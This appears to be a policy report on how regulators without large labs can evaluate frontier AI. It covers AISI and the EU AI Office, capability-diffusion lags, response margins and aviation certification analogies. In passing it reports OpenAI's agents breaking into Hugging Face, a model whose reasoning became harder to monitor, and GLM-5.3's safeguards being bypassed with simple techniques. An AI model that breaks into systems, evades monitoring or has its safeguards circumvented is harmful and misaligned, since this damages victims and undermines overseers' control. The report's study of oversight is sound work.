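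### Britain and the EU

In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The EU's AI Office began in 2024 with about €46 million, roughly 40% of the British sum. By 2025 AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That would cover almost two years at the 2025 rate, but the announcement does not specify how long the money has to last.

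The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate of Britain's science ministry. Its staff cannot order a developer to hand over a model, or fine one that refuses. AISI can pay well by government standards, and has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, including a large allowance for technical skills. Frontier developers can pay several times as much, so AISI also relies on its reputation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* points out that the British and American institutes hired prominent researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who could attract others. It also cites a study that found that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, which makes hiring easier in London than in Brussels.

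In 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have about 140 staff, a total comparable with AISI's. But the 140 included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of the office's five original units dealt with AI safety. The others had jobs such as promoting AI in European industry. The office's safety team therefore started out much smaller than AISI's, although the gap may have narrowed since. The office also has to hire most of its technical staff on the EU's fixed pay scales.

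The AI Office can make up some of the shortfall with outside help. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks, and in 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical work on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But its own staff still have to choose the right tests and understand the results. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate. She said proper testing needs highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time (InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026)).

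### Other countries

France took a cheaper approach. Since 2025, its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, has coordinated four existing public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. This gave France skilled staff quickly, but they also have other work to do.

Germany has no equivalent institute. Its cybersecurity agency covers part of the field, and the Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so a German institute would duplicate some of the AI Office's work. Still, if a developer reported a dangerous new capability, German ministers would have few people of their own to tell them how seriously to take it.

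Outside Europe, countries with powerful computers don't necessarily have strong regulators. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in seven countries and the EU up to August 2026. Japan has a public supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but its 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. Singapore's rules for AI developers are mostly voluntary, though it has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training, and aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028.

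Both countries' figures cover more than AI testing, because scientists in many fields share the supercomputers and most of Singapore's new practitioners will build or use AI rather than check it. Both countries do have a dedicated institute, though. Japan's is inside an existing government technology agency, and Singapore's is in a university research centre.

Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes but has no laboratory close to the scale of AISI's. Sierra Leone has even fewer resources. A laboratory for testing closed frontier models would be a poor use of either country's money, because developers might never give it access. A few people who can question developers' claims and test models in local languages would be much more useful.

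### What the work requires

Testing a frontier model is only one of the jobs a regulator may need to do. These jobs differ a lot in cost and in how much of each a regulator can do from another continent.

| Task | Skills | Access | Equipment | Possible from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a developer's safety report | Experience of AI testing, statistics | The report, and ideally answers to questions | A laptop | Yes |
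| Repeating a test | Software engineering | The same model version, questions, settings and scoring rules | Ordinary computers and money for API use | Yes, though closed models need the developer's help |
| Running an independent evaluation | Machine-learning engineers, plus specialists such as biologists or security researchers | Early access, preferably with safeguards turned off | An isolated test network, and AI chips for open-weight models | Mostly |
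| Checking claims about compute | Data centre engineering, accounting | Chip records, invoices and training logs | Very little | Only roughly |
| Investigating an incident | Digital forensics, knowledge of AI agents | Logs, staff and the model involved | Secure storage and a safe place to replay events | Only the victim's side |

Reading safety reports is the best use of a small regulator's resources. The hard part is noticing where a developer has made a judgement and presented it as a technical result. For example, Martino Lena points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra said the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard, which was a judgement about acceptable risk that no test can settle.

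Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers must make such judgements, and to make each company explain its choices under the same headings. A distant regulator could then quickly see which developer's choices differed from the others'. The list would cost little and require no access to any model, but developers could still write vague explanations.

A second team that repeats a test often gets a different score because it gives the model different tools, more time or more attempts. Scores also vary by chance. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Another laboratory could have got one success or five without contradicting AISI. A regulator that wants a more precise answer has to pay for many more attempts,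 and each one costs more as the tasks get longer.

The main obstacle to independently evaluating a closed model is access. If a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns that the safeguards worked, but not what an attacker could do after getting around them. Testers therefore want a version without safeguards, which developers are reluctant to send abroad. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a government that wants to test a model's hacking skills must also show that its own sandbox can contain the model.

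Open-weight models are much easier to test. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model, and Japan's ABCI has enough chips for more than 700 such servers. Many universities could afford to rent one of these servers for a few weeks, but they would find it harder to hire people who know what to ask the model.

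The arithmetic for checking a developer's claim about training compute is simple. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 29 days. If the developer claimed the chips had run at only 30%, it would understate the total by a quarter. That could matter for a model near the threshold, though the largest models are far above it.

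Satellite images can give a regulator a rough idea of how many chips a site has, as Epoch AI showed at Horinger, but not which model the chips were training or for how long. A regulator needs the developer's logs to find that out, and invoices or electricity records to check the logs against.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a regulator can learn little about an incident from the victim alone. An investigator in Europe could have examined the damage at Hugging Face, but OpenAI held the agents' messages and instructions, so only OpenAI, or an authority able to compel it to hand them over, could establish the cause.

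### Can legal power make up for missing expertise?

A regulator with strong powers can make the developer do much of the work by requiring tests, raw results and explanations in plain language. Developers also have more reason to be accurate if they can be fined for misleading answers. A regulator with a right of access can hire outside testers, as the AI Act allows, so it doesn't need to employ every specialist itself.

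The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic give this view some support, since both companies replied to its formal requests. But the Commission needed some expertise to see that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough, and it will need more to check their replies. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders for full enforcement of the rules. Uuk reports that they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

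The opposite view is that developers share more with testers they trust. A company may be glad to send an unfinished model to experts who will find its flaws but cannot fine the company for them. Its lawyers would be much more careful about what they let an enforcement agency see.

AISI tested a version of Mythos months before ENISA did, which suggests that expertise matters. AISI had spent years working with developers and already had a secure way to handle their models, while ENISA and Anthropic still had to arrange one. The difference can't show that agreement works better than law, because ENISA negotiated its access too.

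Agreements are weak because developers can end them. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before launch, AISI had no legal remedy. Governments may also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That is more than the new money for AISI. The lab and AISI have different jobs, but ministers may hesitate to enter a public dispute with either company.

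Expertise seems scarcer than legal powers, because a parliament can copy another country's law within a year or so but can't copy a testing team. The EU would probably gain more from another 50 good testers than from another legal power. Britain already has the testers and would gain more from a right of access it could use when a developer refuses.

### The network of AI institutes and shared tests

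Smaller countries can share the work. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed an international network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In one joint exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and used both people and AI models to judge the answers. This is a good way to pool resources because each country contributed something the others lacked. Kenya, for example, can find out without a supercomputer whether a safeguard that works in English fails in Kiswahili.

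A regulator without a laboratory can use the network to get test methods, some results and contacts to call when something goes wrong. It does not get access to closed models, because a developer's agreement with AISI does not automatically extend to a regulator in Nairobi. Members cooperate voluntarily and can withhold results for reasons of national security or commercial secrecy.

### Independent testers

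Nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants in the 2026 summits generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed beyond the government institutes. They also wanted more data on how people use AI, but saw obstacles to collecting it.

A small regulator could require a report from an approved tester instead of testing a model itself. Several regulators could accept the same report, which would save everyone money. But if the developer chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides what becomes public, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing the tester themselves and charging the developer, though a country with little leverage would struggle to make the developer agree.

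Anthropic has gone further than most by committing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company. Martino Lena notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment days after the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. These evaluators could see training and internal use, which a tester with an API cannot. But the commitment is voluntary and gives foreign regulators no right to the findings.

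### Hungary's safety teams

In October 2026 Hungary proposed making such access official through a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, who would join developers' work while a model was still being developed and tested. They could assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a model they judged dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, argues that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough.

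This proposal would give European regulators more information than any of the others, and a member state without a laboratory could benefit from the same team as France. It would also be the hardest to carry out. The EU cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco without the company's consent, and the US government could object even if the company agreed. The government's June order would have required European inspectors at Anthropic to get an American licence to use the company's newest models.

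Staffing would also be a problem. Placing four experts at each of five developers would take 20 people, and the EU would have to recruit them from the same small group that AISI and the developers want to hire. So far FAST is a Hungarian proposal, and no developer has agreed to let an EU team stop its work.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an international board that would evaluate models before release. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, raised the idea with other G7 ministers in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compares the proposed board to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired.

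An international board that tested AI models before release would do more than the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities and recommends standards but does not inspect banks and cannot enforce its recommendations. The AI board would need its own laboratory, or permission to use its members' laboratories, and developers would have to give it access to their models. It might be easier to start with common standards and let national institutes do the testing.

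Developers may also see a benefit in common standards. After the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he hoped such standards would be a path to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*). For a country that relies on models built elsewhere, guaranteed access would be worth more than a share in someone else's test results. But Lehane was describing a forum for democratic countries, and access would be guaranteed only if the US government promised not to cut members off.

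The idea has support. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The three organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back Canada's board. But the board was still only a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon said something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

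### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has more signatures but creates fewer new powers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch government signed the declaration, so its list is probably more reliable. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

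The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and results. These are the most useful promises for a regulator without a laboratory, because an official in Freetown, for example, could compare models without asking each developer for data. The signatories also promised secure channels for whistleblowers and better sharing of information about serious incidents.

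The commitments to testing are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Results about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which a government would most want to see before a model reaches its territory, will often be too sensitive for the repository. To see these results, Sierra Leone would still need a separate, confidential agreement with a country that has them.

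## How much warning does a region get, and what can it prepare in that time?

When a leading closed model gains a new cyberattack skill, a region currently has about four to seven months of warning before an open-weight model has it too. No parliament is likely to pass a law that quickly, and most regulators would struggle to write new guidance. A region can still act in time if it has agreed beforehand what to do. If the leading developer keeps its model secret, the region may get less warning, or none.

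### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the companies that spend most on training. A developer's investment, i, buys a compute budget, b, at the current price of chips. That budget produces a level of performance, p, which depends on how efficient the training methods are:

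b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Smaller developers can then afford performance that only the leaders could reach before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the leaders' spending also buys more performance (the performance effect), so by the time others reach the earlier level, the leaders usually have better models.

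AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months, better methods halved the compute needed for one image recognition task. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $8 million two years later. The rates come from old data, and language models may not follow them exactly.

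At that pace, though, training costs only halve in six and a half months, so cheaper training alone can't explain how a capability gets from a leading American company to everyone else within half a year. Another well-funded developer has to catch up, perhaps partly by distilling the leader's model, and then release the weights. After that, nobody else needs to pay for the training. If someone stole and published the leader's weights, the same thing would happen much sooner.

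The developers that use the most compute don't always reach a new capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models like AlphaFold could help someone design a weapon. A regulator that watched only the largest language models could miss these specialised models.

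### The adaptation buffer

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes a slightly different period, the "adaptation buffer", which gives society time to build defences. It starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it.

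Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that governments should use this time well instead of trying to permanently stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Governments can watch the huge data centres that train the newest models. But a model that could help a novice attack a power grid stays dangerous after better models appear, and a few years later it may run on a gaming laptop. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

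There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task. The other is to delay the spread of those capabilities. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

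The delay depended entirely on Z.ai, and the model's safeguards still seem weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but even strong safeguards would not last long in a model whose weights anyone can alter.

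### How long is the lag?

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

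The estimate of six to seven months measures the lag to October, but Z.ai had planned to release the weights at the end of August. If it kept to that plan, the lag at release was four to five months. The shorter figure is more useful to a regulator because the warning period ends when attackers can download the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares an earlier version, GLM-5.2, with closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the network attacks as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had estimated the gap at six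 to ten months.

The gap seems to have stayed about the same since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

General ability may spread faster than skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found several major open-weight models two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

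But developers may have tuned their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A regulator should therefore use a lag measured for the capability it is worried about, preferably on private questions. A newly released open-weight model may also still need an expensive server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

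### Calculating the margin

A simple formula shows whether a regulator can respond in time:

**margin = diffusion lag − time to detect − time to respond**

A positive margin means that the response is in place before the capability is widely available. Suppose the lag is 6.5 months, the middle of Lee and Barry's range. The regulator takes three months to find out what the leading model can do, about as long as ENISA waited for Mythos 5. It could then respond in one of three ways:

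- A new law takes 24 months, which would be fast for the EU. The margin is 6.5 − 3 − 24 = −20.5 months.
- New guidance under an existing law takes six months. The margin is 6.5 − 3 − 6 = −2.5 months.
- A measure agreed in advance takes three weeks, or about 0.7 months. The margin is 6.5 − 3 − 0.7 = 2.8 months.

The table repeats the calculation for the shortest lag in AISI's July estimate and the longest in its estimate for 2025.

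| Response | Margin if the lag is 4 months | 6.5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law (24 months) | −23 | −20.5 | −17 |
| New guidance (6 months) | −5 | −2.5 | +1 |
| Measure agreed in advance (3 weeks) | +0.3 | +2.8 | +6.3 |

No plausible lag is long enough for a region to pass a new law. With a lag of 6.5 months, a region would have 3.5 months to prepare guidance, but the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice needed about nine months. If the lag falls to four months, even a measure agreed in advance would be ready only about nine days early.

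A region has more control over detection time than over the lag. Cutting detection from three months to one adds two months to every margin, the same gain as persuading every open-weight developer to wait two more months. Toner's earlier starting point would help even more. If testers could forecast a capability two months before any model had it, the six-month guidance would be ready 2.5 months early.

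The example makes several assumptions:

- The lag starts when the leading developer releases its model, and the next capability will spread as fast as the last.
- The regulator begins its response only after it has finished detecting the capability. In practice it could start drafting earlier.
- The response works as soon as it is in place.
- The harm comes from people who use the open-weight model, and not from the leading developer's own model.

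The third assumption is often too optimistic, especially for software. Project Glasswing members used their early access to Anthropic's models to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

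Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI tested it the same month. In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks and called on organisations to act (Uren, 2026). The weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's score, were due for release two months later. About half of the lag between the two models had passed before the joint warning, although individual agencies may have warned organisations sooner.

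### When the developer keeps its model secret

Published estimates measure the lag from when a leading model becomes available, but its developer may have been using it internally for months by then. Raschka makes the same point about his own figures.

Suppose a developer uses a model secretly for two months before releasing it. How much this shortens a region's warning depends on how the followers catch up. If they need the released model to distil from, the secrecy delays them too, so the region still gets 6.5 months of warning after the release and loses only the chance to start preparing two months earlier.

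If the followers are working towards the same capability on their own, the secrecy does not slow them down. They might have it 6.5 months after the leader first did, which is 4.5 months after the release. The margin for the measure agreed in advance would then fall from 2.8 months to 0.8, and it would be negative if the secrecy lasted four months.

A secret model can also cause harm directly, which neither case covers. Hugging Face had no warning before OpenAI's agents broke in, and one of the models involved was an internal research model. The diffusion lag is irrelevant to such an incident because the capability doesn't have to spread before someone outside the company is harmed. Only the developer, its staff or an authority with access to the developer's internal work could warn a region.

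### Does slow adoption give regulators more time?

Many effects of AI arrive only when organisations change how they work, and this can take much longer than six months. A bank that wants to use a new model has to connect it to its records, check its answers and train its staff. Some regulators may therefore have years to prepare for a capability that is already widely available.

An open-weight model may be less useful to an employer than its test scores suggest. Negele and colleagues found that early studies of AI agents in office work were inconclusive. Some surveys found signs of higher productivity, while others found a negligible effect, which some attributed to disorganised company data. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work. None reliably met its standards, and open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

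Negele and colleagues also warn against judging what AI can do by how many companies use it. Attackers don't need to wait for companies to adopt it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the argument that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Attackers can also afford to fail many times. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

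AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop an attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But slow adoption of AI doesn't help defenders, because a hospital that takes years to adopt it for patient care will probably be just as slow to adopt it for security.

A regulator should therefore plan for deliberate misuse around the diffusion lag, and for ordinary use around the slower pace of adoption. Where the law requires approval before use, the regulator can also set the pace of adoption.

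### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a regulator with plenty of time has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Later the effects are clear, but people and companies depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

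The AI Act shows how hard it is to foresee AI's effects. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on these models during the negotiations. The Commission could not enforce that chapter until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

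Delaying rules can exempt more systems from them, as the EU's high-risk duties show. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for the listed uses from that August to 2 December 2027. Uuk notes that some organisations using such systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights from that date. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies another 16 months to sell recruitment and credit software that may stay exempt for years.

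The EU also had a good reason to wait, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. Companies would have had to guess what the duties meant, and some might have spent a lot on the wrong safeguards. The EU could have reduced the damage if it had postponed the duties but kept the original cut-off date for existing systems.

The Code of Practice is easier to revise than the Act, and the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. But drafting the Code took nine months, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

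A region can also choose measures that would be useful however AI develops, so that it doesn't need to predict the future correctly before it starts. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, assesses more than 40 options for Europe against five scenarios, including one in which progress slows and one in which AI automates its own development. It keeps 20 options, six of which are very urgent in the researchers' judgement. These six include AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

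### What can a region agree in advance?

| Measure | What the region decides beforehand | Does it need the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability triggers | Which test result starts which response | Usually for closed models, not for open weights |
| Rules on use | What local organisations may do with AI, and with what checks | No |
| Reporting duties | Who must report what, and how quickly | For events inside the company, but not for reports from local victims |
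| Exercises | Who takes decisions in a crisis, and how they reach each other | No, though it would help |
| Stronger defences | Faster updates, tested backups, more trained staff | No, though early access to the best models would help |
| Emergency powers | Who can order a restriction, for how long and on what evidence | To withdraw a closed model, but not to disconnect local systems |

**Capability triggers** save time because officials decide what to do before the test result arrives. A region could use two stages. If a closed model completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts, hospitals and power companies would have to test their backups and install urgent updates within days. If an open-weight model did the same, they would also have to disconnect old systems that they could not update.

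Mythos Preview would have set off the first stage in April 2026. GLM-5.2 would not have set off the second in June, because on average it stalled at about step 11 of the attack. The weakness of this design is that, with only ten attempts, a model can pass or fail by chance. A region could require a second team to confirm the result before the expensive second stage, but should probably accept some false alarms in the first, since testing a backup is useful anyway.

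A foreign regulator usually needs help to learn how a closed model performed in testing. It may have to test open-weight models itself, because the US government's voluntary framework for early access does not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web.

**Rules on use** apply to the hospital, bank or employer using a model, so a region can enforce them without knowing who made the model or how. They can require a person to check certain decisions, or forbid some uses until the organisation has evidence that the system is safe. They suit the slower pace at which organisations adopt AI, but they don't stop criminals who are already breaking the law.

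**Reporting duties** help a region detect threats sooner, but only if the reports arrive on time. A duty on developers could cover dangerous capabilities found during internal use as well as incidents, but it would work much better in the jurisdiction that hosts them than elsewhere. Any region can require its own hospitals and companies to report attacks, but these reports come after the damage has begun, and the victim may not know whose model was responsible, as with Hugging Face.

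Exercises show whether a response planned to take three weeks actually does. A government could rehearse an attack on several hospitals at once, or the sudden loss of a model that local companies rely on. It should hold at least one exercise outside office hours, because the American order that shut off Anthropic's models arrived on a Friday evening. Toner also recommends plans for recovering from a major AI-driven cyberattack across the whole economy.

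**Stronger defences** are the best investment for a region with little influence over developers, because they work whichever model an attacker uses. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment to defend against biological threats. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

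Defences take a long time to build, so a region should start before any trigger goes off. It may run short of staff before it runs short of software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes how a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. He sees the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were joining the effort to fix the flaws. This is a reasonable view of a single month, but the same people could not keep up that pace if such waves came every few months.

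Emergency powers have the most obvious limits, since even the Commission relies on the developer to withdraw a closed model. A region could order local cloud companies to stop offering an open-weight model. That would stop many ordinary users but few attackers, because attackers can run their own copies or rent a server abroad.

A region can order a vulnerable local system disconnected without the developer's help, and the order can take effect within hours. Disconnection can do a lot of harm, for example if a hospital loses access to its patients' records. The region should decide beforehand which systems can safely go offline, who may give the order, when it expires and how the affected organisation can appeal.

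## How do aviation authorities approve aircraft and equipment designed abroad?

The aviation authority in the country where an aircraft was designed examines the design, and authorities elsewhere mostly accept its findings or recheck only the parts that worry them. This lets a country with no aircraft industry keep its airlines safe, but it also lets one authority's mistake spread around the world, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

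### The state of design

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on international civil aviation. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. Under Article 33, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards (ICAO, 2011). The standards are in Annex 8 to the convention.

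An airliner needs two approvals. A type certificate approves the design and covers every aircraft built to it. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. The country that registers the aircraft, called the state of registry, issues the airworthiness certificate.

Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production* defines the state of design as the country with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design. That country's aviation authority issues the original type certificate and remains responsible for the design afterwards. If it finds a dangerous defect, it issues an airworthiness directive and sends it to the states of registry. The directive is a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or to change how pilots fly it.

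Suppose an airline in Sierra Leone buys a Brazilian airliner. Brazil's aviation authority has examined the design and collects defect reports from every country where that model flies. Sierra Leone's authority has to check that the airline trains its pilots, maintains the aircraft and carries out each airworthiness directive. It needs good inspectors, but it doesn't need a wind tunnel or a team of structural engineers.

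The state of design is only required to share mandatory information. Manufacturers also publish a lot of other technical advice, and some countries make airlines follow it. A working paper for the ICAO Assembly warns that these countries can't count on the state of design to support the extra requirements.

### An American airliner comes to Europe

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must validate the design before a European airline can fly the aircraft.

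A bilateral safety agreement between the EU and the United States governs validation. The detailed rules are in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The seventh revision took effect in November 2023 and an amendment followed in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. An American design can reach Europe by three routes:

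| Route | Typical case | What EASA does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A repair, or a routine change that leaves the certificate as it was | Nothing, because the FAA's approval counts in Europe automatically | None |
| Streamlined validation | A routine change that needs a new certificate | Checks that the papers are complete and issues its own certificate | 15 working days for a design change |
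| Technical validation | A new airliner, or a change that involves new technology | Examines selected parts of the design | Depends on the project |

The MAX 10 is a longer version of an existing aircraft, so in principle it could count as a routine change. But a change needs technical validation if it involves new technology, a special condition (a rule written for a feature that the existing rules don't cover) or anything on EASA's published list of safety concerns. EASA (2025) includes human factors on this list for all new types and derivatives. If Boeing applied today, the MAX 10 would therefore almost certainly need technical validation, which works like this:

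- Boeing applies through the FAA. The FAA sends EASA a package that describes every novel feature, special condition and exemption, and how Boeing has shown that the design meets the rules.
- EASA's specialists learn about the design in meetings and on familiarisation flights. They may not use the flights to repeat the FAA's tests.
- EASA writes a work plan listing the areas it will examine. It must limit the plan to the features that made technical validation necessary, and the FAA will challenge anything else.
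- Even in these areas, EASA has to justify reading a test report. It might do so because the issue is new to it, or because a similar aircraft has had an accident.
- The FAA checks the rest of the aircraft against EASA's rules on EASA's behalf. It then certifies that the aircraft complies, and EASA issues its own certificate.

Novelty and accident history therefore determine how closely EASA looks. Its list also covers topics on which EASA and the FAA read similar rules differently. For example, the FAA accepts the position of the cockpit lever as an indication of the wing flaps' position, whereas EASA wants a reading from the flaps themselves.

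The process is weakest at the start, when the FAA decides whether a change is routine. EASA must proceed on that basis even if it disagrees. It can audit the decision later, but it can't use the audit to question the certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition. If neither Boeing nor the FAA notices that a feature is novel, EASA may never look at it.

Once the aircraft is in service, European authorities report defects to the FAA. The FAA investigates them and issues directives, which EASA normally adopts. EASA can ask the FAA for design data and test findings, and if the two agencies disagree, EASA can issue its own directive after consulting the FAA.

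### What the FAA did not see

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to an older 737. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

In both accidents a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but didn't add the extension to the certification plans.

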